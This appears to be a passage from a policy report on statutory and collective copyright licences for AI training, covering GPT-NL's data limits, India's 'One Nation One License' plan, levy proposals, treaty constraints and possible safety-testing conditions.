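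Keller concludes that GPT-NL's own policy, not copyright law, held it back, since Apertus also respected copyright law and did much better. He adds that publishers will earn little from half of GPT-NL's revenue because few people want to buy the model. He prefers a deployment levy, a charge on the revenue of AI services in use.

His comparison, as he acknowledges, is not a controlled experiment. He points out that Apertus-8B is the smaller model, so size can't explain its better results, but it trained on about eight times as many tokens. At six operations per weight per token, training it took roughly 7.2 × 10²³ operations, against 3.0 × 10²³ for GPT-NL. That is more than twice as much computation, and the two models also trained on different mixtures of text.

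There is also evidence that a developer can build a respectable model without unlicensed text, at least in English. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, old books and government documents. Two models called Comma, each with 7 billion weights, were trained on this text, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. Both performed about as well as models trained on the same amount of unlicensed text, such as the first two generations of Llama. They were weaker on questions about everyday activities, probably because few blogs about hobbies carry an open licence. Much newer models of similar size did better, but they had trained on many times more text.

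Even the Comma model trained on two trillion tokens used less than a third as much computation as GPT-NL, so a refusal to use unlicensed text can't by itself explain why GPT-NL scored so poorly. GPT-NL applied a stricter version of that policy than the Common Pile, which includes Wikipedia, and Dutch has far less openly licensed text than English. Rijgersberg notes that a single European web crawl, HPLT, contains more than 150 billion Dutch tokens, well over twice what GPT-NL had. Keller is probably right that web text would have helped, though it is hard to say how much of the gap it would have closed.

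Before Keller wrote, GPT-NL's product manager, Saskia Lensink, had argued in TNO's progress report that the model did not have to equal the world's best straight away as long as it added value in practice. The technology news site IO+ described GPT-NL in April as a tool for structured settings such as government and finance, where reliability and control matter more than flexibility. A model does not need to store much knowledge to summarise a document or answer questions from it.

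But GPT-NL also did worse than Meta's Llama 3.1 at finding and combining information in a text it was given. On a group of tests of this skill, with a text of roughly 3,000 words, GPT-NL averaged 80% after its second pass, while Llama 3.1 averaged 95%. Better evidence should come from the pilots, in which Dutch public bodies are comparing GPT-NL with the models they already use to answer citizens' questions and write clearer letters. In June 2026 CENL, the association of Europe's national librarians, reported that the project expected to launch a public version at the end of the year.

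### Experiments that isolate the data

To find out what copyrighted text contributes, researchers have to train otherwise similar models with and without it. The National Library of Norway and two Norwegian universities did this in the Mímir project, and *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) reports the results. The team assembled two collections of text, one with books and newspapers controlled by publishers and one without. It trained models with 7 billion weights on each, made further versions by adding only certain types of material, and compared them all on a wide range of Norwegian tasks.

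Adding newspapers and books together tended to improve the models, but adding fiction seemed to make them worse. This suggests that a public agency wanting a model for office work in Norwegian should first try to get newspapers and non-fiction. The tests covered tasks such as reading comprehension and translation, and a test of storytelling might favour fiction.

Some of the Norwegian models started from the weights of Mistral 7B, an open model from a French company, while others were trained from scratch. The models trained from scratch show the effect of copyrighted data more clearly. Mistral has not disclosed its training data, so a model built on its weights may already have learned from copyrighted books even if the Norwegian team gave it none. A public developer that saved money by adapting a company's open model would have the same problem. It could pay for every Norwegian work it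 added and still not know whether the company had paid for the works it used.

Excluding sites that opt out appears to weaken a model much less than excluding a small country's newspapers. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), by a group that included several of Apertus's developers, compared models with 1.5 billion weights trained on web data with and without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. The difference in general knowledge was close to zero, presumably because other sites repeat most widely known facts. However, removing the major scientific publishers reduced performance in biomedicine.

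This supports Keller's view that Apertus gave up little by honouring opt-outs, but the experiment has limits. A small model can't store many rare facts, so losing the pages that contain them may not hurt its performance. More sites may also opt out over time. The experiment compared different selections of web pages, so it could not measure the value of text that crawlers never reached, such as a paywalled archive.

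In *Cloze Encounters* (2025), Jia and Nagaraj tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 12,916 books, some of which appeared in Books3, a collection of pirated books that developers had used for training. They asked each model to fill in a character's name that had been removed from a passage. The models did better on books in Books3. Those books might have been easier for other reasons, so the researchers used the collection's uneven coverage of publication years to estimate the effect of being in Books3, and still found an improvement.

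The effect was larger for less popular books. A model can learn about *Harry Potter* from reviews, quotations and fan sites, but it may have no source for an obscure novel except the text itself. But filling in a name tests memory, and a model that remembers a book well may also reproduce parts of it, which the copyright owner would want to prevent. The study shows that access to a book makes a model more familiar with that book, which is a much narrower benefit than improving the model overall.

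Copyrighted text seems most valuable where it has few substitutes, as in smaller languages, specialised research and little-known works. A public model for general use in English would gain least. This complicates the case for a statutory licence in the United States, since American public developers already have the Common Pile and much other English text. Norway or the Netherlands would gain more, but a licence covering only domestic works would give their developers fairly little text.

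### Permission without a copy

A statutory licence gives permission to copy a work but doesn't provide access to it. This was rarely a problem under the American music licences, because a radio station could buy the record. But a newspaper's complete archive isn't sold in shops, and a publisher that lost the right to refuse training could still keep its paywall. The licence wouldn't necessarily allow a developer to get around that paywall, since American law separately prohibits bypassing technical controls on access.

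Developers can buy printed books and scan them, as Anthropic did. At an assumed $10 a book, buying and scanning a million books would cost $10 million before any royalties, or about two-thirds of GPT-NL's starting budget. Each public developer would have to repeat the work unless the licence also allowed them to share the scans.

National libraries already have many of these works. The KB, the Dutch national library, has sat on GPT-NL's content board since 2024 and says it has given the project copyright-free Dutch texts from its collections. Its copyrighted holdings would be far more useful for questions about modern life, and a licence could let the library hand over those it has in digital form. Dutch university libraries were in a similar position. Their consortium, UKB (2026), asked its copyright working group to establish which material in university repositories they could offer for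 training GPT-NL. A statutory licence would give these institutions the permission they lacked.

The state of the files matters too. TNO needed help from the non-profit Open State Foundation to extract government records and make them usable, though copyright was not the obstacle. Scans from the Dutch National Archives had an error rate of about 8%, and the team classed them as low-quality data. A library that has only scanned images of old newspapers would have to correct the text or pass on the errors.

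Many countries have legal deposit laws, which require publishers to give a national library a copy of everything they publish. Norway has one, and its National Library has also scanned most of its older books, so the Mímir team could study copyrighted works at a scale few other public bodies could match. The Netherlands relies on voluntary deposit. In Britain the law covers electronic publications, but a deposit library may show each one to only one reader at a time, on its own premises. A British statutory licence for training would do little for these libraries unless Parliament also relaxed that rule.

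A legislature could instead oblige owners to deliver usable files. Section 112 of American copyright law is a small precedent. It allows broadcasters and webcasters to make certain temporary copies of recordings. If an owner's copy protection prevents this, the owner must provide a way around it where that is technically feasible and economically reasonable. If the owner doesn't in time, the broadcaster may break the protection without liability.

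A broader duty could face constitutional objections in the United States. In *Valancourt Books v. Garland* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government took private property without compensation when it demanded physical copies of a small publisher's books. The court reasoned that the publisher got nothing in return because it owned its copyrights whether or not it complied. Congress might avoid the problem by paying for the files or by making delivery a condition of receiving royalties. A digital copy also costs almost nothing to send, although an owner could reply that it would lose a great deal if the archive leaked.

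The danger of leaks is a good reason to send the files to one trusted library instead of to every licensee. If the library had enough computing power, developers could train on its machines without taking the texts away.

### Data and computing power

A larger collection of text takes more computation to use. Training a model of a given size on twice as many tokens costs twice as much. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated how much is gained in return in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

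loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The second falls as the model grows, and the third falls as it trains on more text.

For GPT-NL the second term is about 0.12 and the third 0.15, which gives a loss of 1.96. For Apertus-8B they are 0.17 and 0.08, which gives 1.95. The formula predicts almost equal performance because GPT-NL's greater size makes up for its shorter training. It is a rough guide, since Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to mostly English text and it treats every token as equally useful. Still, it suggests that the amount of training does not explain the wide gap on Dutch tests. The mixture of text is a more likely cause, which strengthens Keller's argument, though a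 fault in GPT-NL's training could also explain the gap.

By the same formula, a news archive's size adds almost nothing to a model. Twenty billion tokens are about 1% of GPT-NL's training data, and 1% more average text would reduce its predicted loss by about 0.0004. If the Dutch newspapers improved the model, it was because they contained words, people and events that the rest of the data lacked. One pass through the archive takes only about 1% of the computation of the whole training run.

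GPT-NL trained on 88 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. At an assumed rent of €2.50 per chip per hour, that comes to just under €1 million, even if every chip ran the whole time. The upfront licences that the project rejected would have cost millions. For a developer of this size, copyrighted data at market prices could therefore cost more than computing, and a low statutory rate would significantly reduce the total cost.

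More computing power would have helped GPT-NL as well, but only with more text. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens, the number used for Apertus, would cost nearly €8 million at the same rental rate and reduce its predicted loss from 1.96 to 1.89. GPT-NL had only 549 billion unique tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that a model learns almost as much from repeated text as from new text for up to about four passes, after which the benefit fades. GPT-NL's training had already made three passes, so its data policy would soon have limited the benefit of a bigger computing grant.

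A European builder in this position would do best to start with the web text that Article 4 already lets it use for free, then pay for enough computing to train on it. After that, a statutory licence would help most, by giving it access to newspapers, non-fiction and research that the web lacks. A builder with plenty of web text but only 88 chips could not train on all the works in a licence covering millions, so it would gain more from a small, well-chosen archive. Frontier developers have far more computing power and could use all the works.

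Neither resource replaces the examples that teach a model to follow instructions. GPT-NL's annotators had written only about 10,000 of these by early 2026. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues gave the same instruction training to GPT-NL and to OLMo 2, which had seen about six times as many tokens, and found OLMo 2 only marginally better. They inferred that good instructions mattered more than the scale of the earlier training for the tasks they wanted. However, they used another language model to judge the answers and took the test questions from the same sources as the instructions. OLMo 2 was also at a disadvantage in Dutch because its developers had trained it mainly on English.

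Governments, not publishers, hold some of the text that public models most need. The European research project NARRATE compared existing models' knowledge of the Netherlands and Belgium, and found that the mix of training data mattered more than size. Models with 3 billion weights beat some with 24 billion. Most of the models did fairly well on books and other cultural material, but much worse on Belgian statistics and government information. The project compared finished models and did not run an experiment, so other differences between them may have contributed. If the finding is right, a government that wants a better public model could start by publishing its own records in a form developers can use.

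## How a statutory licence for AI training would work

The most detailed official design for a training licence comes from India. The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which oversees the country's Copyright Office, appointed a committee in April 2025 to study AI and copyright. On 8 December, DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025) set out the committee's proposal for a mandatory blanket licence covering every copyrighted work that a developer can lawfully obtain.

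The content industry's representatives unanimously asked for voluntary licensing, and most technology companies asked for a free exception. The committee rejected both. It argued that voluntary licensing would shut out newcomers, because established companies had already collected their data, and that a free exception would leave creators unpaid. It also criticised India's existing statutory licence for broadcasters, under which setting a rate takes years and a broadcaster must identify, notify and pay each owner separately. The new plan keeps the set royalty but replaces the separate payments with a single one.

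### One developer's path through India's plan

Suppose a company in Bengaluru wants to train a model on Indian news, novels and web pages. It must obtain each work lawfully. It can crawl open websites and buy books, but it can't break copy protection or bypass a paywall. Once it has lawful access, it can train on the work without asking anyone, and the owner can't refuse.

Arul George Scaria, a law professor at the National Law School of India University, objects that the committee never defined lawful access. He imagines a subscriber to a database of law journals whose contract allows downloads only for personal use, while the publisher sells a separate, much more expensive licence for AI training. If training under the subscription is lawful, the publisher loses its market for the training licence; otherwise, publishers can regain the right to refuse training by restricting it in their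 contracts.

The committee said developers would need no further consent once they had paid for access, which suggests the cheap subscription would be enough. Parliament could settle this with a rule that contracts cannot override the licence, like the one protecting research organisations in Article 3 of the EU directive. But the plan would not oblige a publisher to sell the company a subscription.

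An AI company would file a form with a new collecting body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, describing the types of work it used for training and where they came from. It would pay no royalties until the model earned money. From then on, it would pay a fixed percentage of the model's gross global revenue every year, whether or not it made a profit.

The committee chose a flat percentage because no known method can measure how much a single work contributes to a large model. It pointed to Indian radio stations, which had to pay music owners 2% of their advertising revenue. Officials, lawyers, economists and technical experts would set the rate, along with one member from the collecting body and one representative of AI developers. They would review it every three years, and anyone affected could challenge it in court. This process should cost a university less than a trial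 before the American Copyright Royalty Board, but the plan reserves no seat for public AI developers.

If the rate were 1%, a company that earned ₹500 million a year worldwide from its model would owe ₹5 million a year. The committee suggested a proportionate discount for data that a developer owns or has under contract, so the company would owe ₹2.5 million if half its training data qualified. It would owe a separate royalty on any version it trained further on other people's specialised material, such as news.

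A charge on global revenue is only loosely related to a developer's sales in India or its use of Indian text. A developer might earn 2% of its revenue from Indian customers, and Indian text might make up an even smaller share of its training data, yet India would charge a percentage of all its revenue. If twenty countries adopted the same rule at 1% each, the developer would owe a fifth of its global revenue. CCIA (2026), an American trade body for technology companies, asked India to avoid any rule that applied outside its borders.

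*Takshashila Policy Advisory*, a submission from a Bengaluru think tank, predicts that Indian start-ups would move to Singapore or the United States to escape the charge. If the law covered every model sold in India, companies that moved but kept selling there would still owe the charge, though India might struggle to collect it. The submission also warns that foreign developers might leave the Indian market, just as platforms stopped carrying news in Canada after a law required them to pay publishers. Meta did block news there, but Google kept carrying it and agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Many developers would probably stay in India too if the rate were low, because the market is large.

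The company would also owe royalties on models it trained before the law existed, if it still earned money from them. The committee described this back payment as a correction rather than a punishment, since newcomers would otherwise pay while established companies did not. It left unclear whether the royalties would cover revenue from before the law took effect. Paying them would not settle old disputes, because courts would still judge past copying under the old law. A developer that had trained on pirated books could owe royalties and still face a lawsuit over the piracy.

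### A public builder with no revenue

A university that trained a model under this plan and gave the model away would owe nothing. The plan would charge academic researchers only if they or their licensees made money from the model, although the film-industry site Creative First warned that fees would stifle even these researchers.

The difficulty starts when someone else earns money from the university's model. The committee expects a developer that licenses out a model to make sure the royalty gets paid, either by paying it or by requiring payment in its contracts. A university could manage this with a single hospital chain, but it would be much harder with a model that anyone can download, because the university would not know who was using it. A clause requiring payment would also conflict with the standard definition of open source, which forbids licences from charging a royalty on resale.

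Parliament could avoid the problem by requiring whoever sells the service to pay and freeing the original developer from any responsibility. The committee came close to this when it proposed that the buyer of a model take over the payments.

The committee assumed that developers might sell or license their training data to others, but it did not say that the blanket licence would let them hand over copies of the works. A public developer that publishes its data for inspection would need that permission in the statute. The committee also did not explain how the royalty would apply to openly licensed works. A developer that used only such works might have to pay for material that its authors had already let everyone use for free.

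Some public builders, such as GPT-NL, plan to charge for their models. India's electronics ministry, which supported the licensing plan, asked that developers below a minimum revenue owe nothing. The committee refused, reasoning that a developer with little revenue would owe little anyway.

A public developer with little revenue would owe little in royalties but would still have to prepare accounts. At 1%, a university that earned ₹1 million from a translation service would owe ₹10,000, which could easily be less than the cost of preparing them. Exempting developers below a revenue threshold would help small public ones a good deal and cost copyright owners very little.

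The plan would give public developers legal certainty without upfront payment, but frontier developers would get the same works on the same terms. Because it also has no safety condition, it would widen access to data without favouring public developers or those committed to safety.

### Support and opposition in India

Nasscom, the trade body for India's technology industry, was the committee's main dissenter. It wants a free exception for both commercial and non-commercial training, which would let owners opt out with a machine-readable notice on open websites and by contract for everything else. It called the mandatory fee a "tax or levy on innovation", according to a report carried by LexisNexis.

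Rightsholders object to losing control of their works. The Indian Music Industry, which represents record companies, wants owners to be able to authorise or refuse training. The Indian Broadcasting and Digital Foundation suggested platforms on which developers could license many works directly from their owners. The Motion Picture Association, which represents companies such as Netflix and Paramount, opposed any change to copyright law.

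Scaria agrees with Nasscom that the plan is really a tax, but he doesn't object to taxing AI companies. He complains that a statutory licence normally covers something that would otherwise infringe copyright, such as playing a song on the radio, and that nobody had established that training infringes copyright in India. He suggests that the government call the charge an AI tax and share the proceeds with more than a few big copyright holders.

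The Delhi High Court's provisional ruling for OpenAI has since strengthened his premise. Parliament could still be right to create a licence, since the US Congress created one for composers after they lost the piano-roll case. But Parliament would have to stop developers from relying on fair dealing, or they would have no reason to pay.

Takshashila supports Nasscom's exception and would add cooperatives that pool works and bargain with developers on the owners' behalf. It fears that India's single collecting body would become the only buyer of Indian works for training. The body could not force the price down, because a government committee would set it. But owners of unusually valuable material could not bargain for more either, and Takshashila is right that competing cooperatives would let them.

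The Indian committee's main argument against an opt-out is that small creators often don't know about it and can't check whether developers respect it. Cooperatives might help, but only their members. Under either system, a public builder could train on open-web works whose owners didn't object, but only the statutory licence would let it use newspapers and scientific journals that did.

### Where the plan stands

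The government extended its consultation to 6 February 2026, according to Storyboard18. In December, an official had said that a second paper, on whether copyright protects works made with AI, would follow in about two months, according to Rediff's *AI Copyright*. The Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported on 4 October that the committee had still not prepared it. The licence doesn't depend on the second paper, but the delay suggests that legislation is not close.

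Europe has moved away from a similar idea. A 2025 study for the European Parliament, which DPIIT quotes at length, includes a draft clause that would let developers train on lawfully accessible works in return for fair payment through collecting societies. Owners could not waive the payment. The draft is unclear about whether owners can refuse, because one paragraph permits training and another seems to let owners keep their works out.

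In 2026 the European Parliament rejected a flat-rate licence for all training, as ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports. It instead recommended voluntary collective licences for each creative sector, and wanted copyright owners to be able to exclude their works. Its resolution is not law, but it makes a mandatory licence on the Indian model unlikely in the EU for now.

### Extended collective licences

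Under an extended collective licence, the Bengaluru company would have to negotiate before training. It might agree on a price and a list of permitted uses with a collecting society that represented most Indian newspaper publishers. The company could then also train on articles from publishers outside the society, unless those publishers had opted out. It would pay when the contract required, which could be before it had earned anything from the model.

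The Indian committee cites conditions that the European Broadcasting Union has set out for such schemes. The society must represent a large share of the owners in its field and pay non-members on the same terms as members. It must also let non-members leave the scheme at any time, search for missing owners, and hold their money for some years. Article 12 of the EU's copyright directive has similar safeguards. It also confines each licence to one country, so a consortium like OpenEuroLLM would need a separate licence in every country where it copied works.

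The right to leave at any time is hard to apply to AI. A library can take a book off its website when the author objects, but a developer can't easily remove one book from a trained model. A workable compromise is GPT-NL's option of continuing to pay publishers after they withdraw, until its next version.

The Indian committee rejected this kind of licence mainly because a collecting society could hold out for a high price, which a large company could pay and a start-up could not. This objection also applies to universities, and is much stronger than the committee's concern about orphan works, whose owners nobody can find. Covering missing owners is one of the main reasons for extending a licence to non-members. The committee also worried about industries that have no collecting society.

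However, a collecting society that can refuse a licence could also offer a university a cheap one and charge a frontier developer the full price, without waiting for a legislature to define a public developer. The Dutch publishers' generosity to GPT-NL suggests that some owners would offer a similar discount to a local non-profit. A government could also pay for a public developer's licence, as it might for a public library's.

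Some creators have opposed this milder design too. Spain's culture ministry published a draft decree in November 2024 that would have allowed extended collective licences for training general-purpose AI models. Groups of writers and artists opposed it even though their members could have opted out, and the ministry withdrew it in January 2025. The US Copyright Office prefers extended collective licensing to a compulsory licence, partly because statutory rates are difficult to undo. It has suggested that Congress consider extended collective licensing if voluntary licensing fails.

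### Levies on AI services

*Beyond AI and copyright* (Keller, 2025) proposed a deployment levy on commercial systems trained on publicly available information. In an essay for Bot Populi, Keller argues that payment should wait until a service reaches the market, because nobody knows during training what a model will be worth or which works will make it valuable. Once the service is on sale, it has revenue that a government can measure.

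The Bengaluru company would notice little difference between this levy and India's plan, since both would let it train first and pay out of revenue later. But India's plan would pay only copyright owners, which Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) calls its fundamental shortcoming. Keller wants to share the levy's proceeds with libraries, public broadcasters, open-access publishers and projects such as Wikipedia, because developers have used their work too, and to spend some of the money on public AI models.

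Research and open-source models would be exempt, so a public developer could pay no levy and still receive a grant from it. This would favour public developers much more clearly than anything in India's plan. It would also make them compete with authors for the money. Novelists might reasonably ask why a levy that the government justified by the use of their books should pay for a university's chips.

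Keller's levy would not depend on owners' consent to training. Owners could still set terms for services that fetch their articles live to answer a user's question, because they control access to their own sites. Keller also accepts that ordinary licensing may work better for music and film.

Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, proposed a levy on different grounds in *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023). He argues that AI companies should pay because their products can replace human writers and artists. Collecting societies would put the money into social and cultural funds that support authors. Because the charge depends on what a system produces, a company could not avoid it by training abroad. But unless the law exempted it, a public developer whose model wrote stories might also have to pay, even if it had trained only on openly licensed text.

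Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, wants a levy on the revenue of every commercial provider that markets or operates models in Europe, including Mistral and its American and Chinese rivals. According to ITPro, the money would go to a European fund for new creative work and the cultural sector, and individual creators would receive nothing for the use of their existing work. In return for the levy, the law would protect developers from lawsuits for training on material accessible online.

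| Design | When payment falls due | Who pays | Can owners refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's plan | Every year once the model earns money | The developer, or whoever takes over the model | No |
| Extended collective licence | When the contract requires | The developer that signs it | Yes, by opting out |
| Keller's levy | Once a commercial service is on the market | Commercial providers | Not for training on public material |
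| Senftleben's levy | Once a provider offers a system that can replace human work | Providers of such systems | The levy itself does not affect this |
| Mensch's levy | As providers earn revenue | All commercial providers active in Europe | Not for training on material accessible online |

### The three-step test

International treaties limit how far a country can restrict foreign owners' rights. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, gives authors the exclusive right to authorise copies of their works. Article 9(2) allows exceptions only if they pass the three-step test. An exception must apply to "certain special cases", must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, has a similar test in Article 13, which governments can enforce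 through trade disputes.

The licences for recording songs and relaying broadcasts have a stronger legal basis, because other articles of the Berne Convention specifically allow countries to set conditions on those uses. No article does so for training on books or photographs, so a licence to copy them for training would have to pass the general test.

In 2000, a WTO panel applied the test to an American law that let many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying. The panel held that an exception needs clear limits and a narrow reach. It also found that an exception conflicts with normal exploitation if it competes with the ways owners earn money from a right, including ways that could plausibly become important. The exemption for businesses, which covered most American bars and restaurants, failed the test.

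India's plan has fairly clear limits but an extremely wide reach, since it covers every kind of work and every developer. It would also displace a market in which news agencies and Reddit already sell training licences. Paying rightsholders might not be enough for the plan to pass the three-step test. When governments agreed the test in 1967, their conference report used photocopying as an example. Making a very large number of copies would conflict with a work's normal exploitation. A business might be allowed to make a smaller but still considerable number if it paid the author fairly, and a few copies for individual or scientific use could be free. Payment can therefore make up for harm to the author's interests, but not for a conflict with normal exploitation.

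A licence reserved for public developers would have a better chance of passing because it would cover far fewer users, leave copyright owners free to sell training licences to companies, and come closer to the scientific copying that the 1967 conference accepted. It would still involve copying on an enormous scale, so it might not be lawful.

Some scholars doubt that the test applies to training at all, and no WTO panel has decided the question. In a 2022 article on national data-mining rules, Senftleben argued that data mining is an automated form of analysis that the treaties were never meant to regulate. If he is right, Japan's free exception is lawful and a paid licence gives owners more than the treaties require. But he was writing about data mining in general, and his argument is harder to apply to a model that produces articles that compete with those it learned from.

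A country that lost such a case might not have to change its law. The United States never repealed the exemption that the panel ruled against, and instead paid $3.3 million to cover three years of European musicians' losses. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can also block a ruling by appealing.

Senftleben's levy would avoid the test because it only collects money and so is not an exception to copyright. Mensch's protection from lawsuits would be an exception, as would any rule in Keller's scheme that allowed training without consent. Mensch and Keller would both send much of the money to people whose works the developer had not copied, which would make it harder to argue that the payment compensates the owners of the works it did copy.

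### Registration as a condition of payment

India's plan would pay only owners who register their works with the collecting society for their field. Under Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention, the enjoyment and exercise of an author's rights "shall not be subject to any formality". The treaty lets each country impose formalities on its own works, so India could require Indian novelists to register, but a novelist from France or Kenya would have grounds to object.

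Under India's plan, authors would lose the right to refuse, so payment would be all they had left. India could answer that every collecting society needs to know whom to pay, and that registration is a way of finding out. But this is a good defence only when authors keep their other rights whether or not they register.

The plan would also let registered owners benefit from other people's failure to register. Suppose a developer trained on a million books and ₹100 million was available for their owners. If only 100,000 books were registered and the society paid the same amount for each, it would pay ₹1,000 per registered book, instead of the ₹100 it would pay if all were registered, and nothing for the other 900,000. The American licence for recording songs also makes payment depend on official records, but no WTO panel has ruled on that either.

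India could reduce the risk by holding the money for unregistered works for several years and letting their owners claim it late. The committee already proposed holding money for three years in fields with no collecting society. India could also accept the catalogues of foreign societies as registration, so a French novelist who belonged to one would not have to do anything.

Extended collective licences raise a related problem, because authors who want to keep control must opt out. In 2016 the EU's highest court ruled against a French scheme that let a collecting society license digital copies of out-of-print books unless the authors objected. The court held that the scheme did not ensure that authors knew about it, and that authors must be able to stop the use of their works without formalities. The 2019 copyright directive now requires publicity before a society licenses non-members' works.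 A society could meet that duty fairly easily for French novelists, but it would struggle to reach the authors of millions of foreign web pages.

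## Making the licence depend on transparency and safety testing

India's plan would require little of developers beyond paying the royalty, but *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026), a British proposal by Javanshir, Sackley and Irvine of the University of Southampton, would add further conditions. Companies could train on copyrighted works only if they pay, disclose their sources and accept an independent audit.

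### The Southampton proposal

Under this plan, British law would state explicitly that training a commercial model on copyrighted works without a licence is infringement. A developer could negotiate licences with owners, or pay a levy for any works those licences didn't cover. The Web Science Institute's *Creative Sovereignty*, a short brief on the same plan, says that any developer that meets the conditions would be guaranteed a licence.

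Javanshir and colleagues illustrate the plan with an imaginary company that trains a music generator on recordings and scores, many of them British. The first training run triggers a payment. The company must also tell an audit body what types of material it used and how much of each, but it does not have to list every song. These types include licensed datasets, web pages, publishers' files, users' contributions and openly licensed works. Six months later the company trains the model further on recent British releases, which triggers a second payment and a new disclosure. Once it sells subscriptions, it also pays a charge that grows with the service.

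The audit body would check whether the company's records and procedures were good enough to support its disclosures, much as a financial auditor does with accounts, and publish its findings. It would not try to reconstruct the training data. A separate trust with a legal duty to creators would collect and distribute the money.

Companies would have to register large systems before offering them in Britain. Those that broke the rules would face fines, exclusion from government contracts and restrictions on the platforms that carry their products. A developer that lost its licence after training would therefore lose its British customers, even though it could keep its model.

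The think tank Onward objects to such rules in *Permission to Learn*, arguing that shutting out models trained abroad under other rules would conflict with the Berne Convention, which treats copyright as territorial, and would drive developers away. Javanshir and colleagues reply that their rules apply to selling a system in Britain, wherever the company trained it. This is a better defence of the disclosures than of the levy on training, which would charge a company in Britain for copying that may have been lawful in California. A safety test would be easier to defend than either, because it concerns the product that British customers use.

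None of the paper's conditions concerns dangerous models, despite its title. The security problem it describes is Britain's dependence on a few American companies. A developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon would still qualify for the licence if it paid the levy and kept good records. Safety testing would have to be added to the plan, and the audit body would need scientists and security specialists as well as data experts.

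The plan also does little for public AI developers. Its levy covers only developers and services above certain sizes, to avoid burdening research and non-commercial work. A British university would therefore escape the levy but gain no new right to train a model for everyday use. If it sold a small translation service, its training might count as commercial and need a licence. Javanshir and colleagues don't explain how a developer too small for the levy would get one, except by negotiating with copyright owners.

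The British government is not close to adopting any of this. According to Chambers' *What now for creatives, rightsholders and AI businesses in the UK*, ministers prefer to watch what other countries do and support industry-led standards. The House of Lords committee that reported in March was keener, and wanted Britain's own AI efforts to go into "sovereign models" whose data and development outsiders could examine (UK Parliament, 2026). A public developer would nearly fit that description, and a licence with disclosure conditions would suit it well.

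### Other bargains over data

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national data trust that would collect text and images from the internet and license them to commercial developers for a share of revenue. The trust could demand audits, and could require developers to offer a model only through a controlled online service instead of releasing the weights.

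These conditions are closer to safety requirements than Southampton's, but Chan and colleagues intended them mainly to protect the quality of information online. Audits would check that a model's output was good enough and that its filters caught poor content. Chan and colleagues dealt with safety separately, as a public good that companies have too little reason to pay for. The trust would fund data that makes models safer, such as people's ratings of harmless and harmful answers, and give it to all developers without requiring them to pass a test.

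They also set aside small teams and open-source developers because they were concerned about the power of large companies. They recognised that the trust would have little influence if companies could collect the same data themselves. They thought a ban on scraping was unworkable, so they suggested either requiring the trust's authorisation for commercial training or introducing a voluntary label similar to Fair Trade.

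*From safe harbours to AI harbours* proposes protecting AI developers from lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. It would build on the approach of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which since 1998 has protected American websites from liability for what their users upload, provided they take steps such as removing infringing material when an owner complains. Under the proposal, data suppliers would disclose where their material came from, developers would stop models from memorising works and would mark their output, and companies running AI services would filter results and handle complaints. A new division of the Copyright Office would certify all three groups. These duties protect copyright owners, so the Office is a sensible place to enforce them.

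No published proposal appears to make a copyright licence depend on testing a model for dangerous abilities, so there is no draft law to assess and no experience of how developers would respond. However, existing safety laws provide most of the conditions such a licence could use.

### Five possible conditions

The cost of each condition matters most to small labs, but few published figures exist for them. The rough estimates here assume that a skilled employee costs $3,000 a week.

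The lightest condition would be a public summary of the training data. The EU's AI Act already requires one from almost every developer that releases a general-purpose model in Europe, including those that give their models away. A copyright office or collecting society could certify the summary, since both routinely handle records of works. A lab with good records might need four weeks, or $12,000, to prepare one. Many public developers already publish much more. A summary alone reveals little about a model's dangers, but it might show that a developer had trained on thousands of virology papers, which would help an evaluator decide what to test.

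A stronger licence would require the developer to test its model and publish the results. The tests might measure how much the model helps a novice grow a pathogen or break into a computer network. A safety regulator would have to choose the tests, because a copyright office could confirm only that the developer had published something. Running ready-made tests on a small model might take eight weeks of staff time, costing $24,000, plus a little computing. Trials in which experts try to extract dangerous help from the model would cost far more.

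A developer that wants a reassuring result can test half-heartedly or let the test questions into the training data. Chan and colleagues' trust would make it harder to train on the questions, because it would supply the data and could keep them out. A national library that supplied files under a statutory licence could also keep the questions out of those files, but not out of data the developer added from elsewhere.

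Giving outside evaluators access to the model would deal with half-hearted testing. Illinois has come closest to requiring this, in a 2026 law for frontier developers known as SB 315. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that auditors must have suitable expertise and none of the conflicts of interest specified in the law. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the report to the state. But the auditors check compliance with the law, which is a different job from testing a model for dangerous abilities. A licence would need evaluators who could do that testing, and a regulator would have to accredit them. If an evaluation cost $200,000, it would take a little over 1% of GPT-NL's starting budget.

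The fourth condition, a duty to report incidents, continues after release. New York gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. California generally allows 15 days. No advance certification is needed, but a regulator must receive the reports and punish developers that hide incidents. Complying might take a small lab five weeks of staff time a year, costing $15,000.

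Public developers would find the duty to report incidents awkward. A university that lets people download its model cannot see what they do with it, so it could report only incidents that someone told it about. Many public projects also end when their grants do, so the licence would have to name an institution to take over the duty. Otherwise, the reports would stop while people were still using the model.

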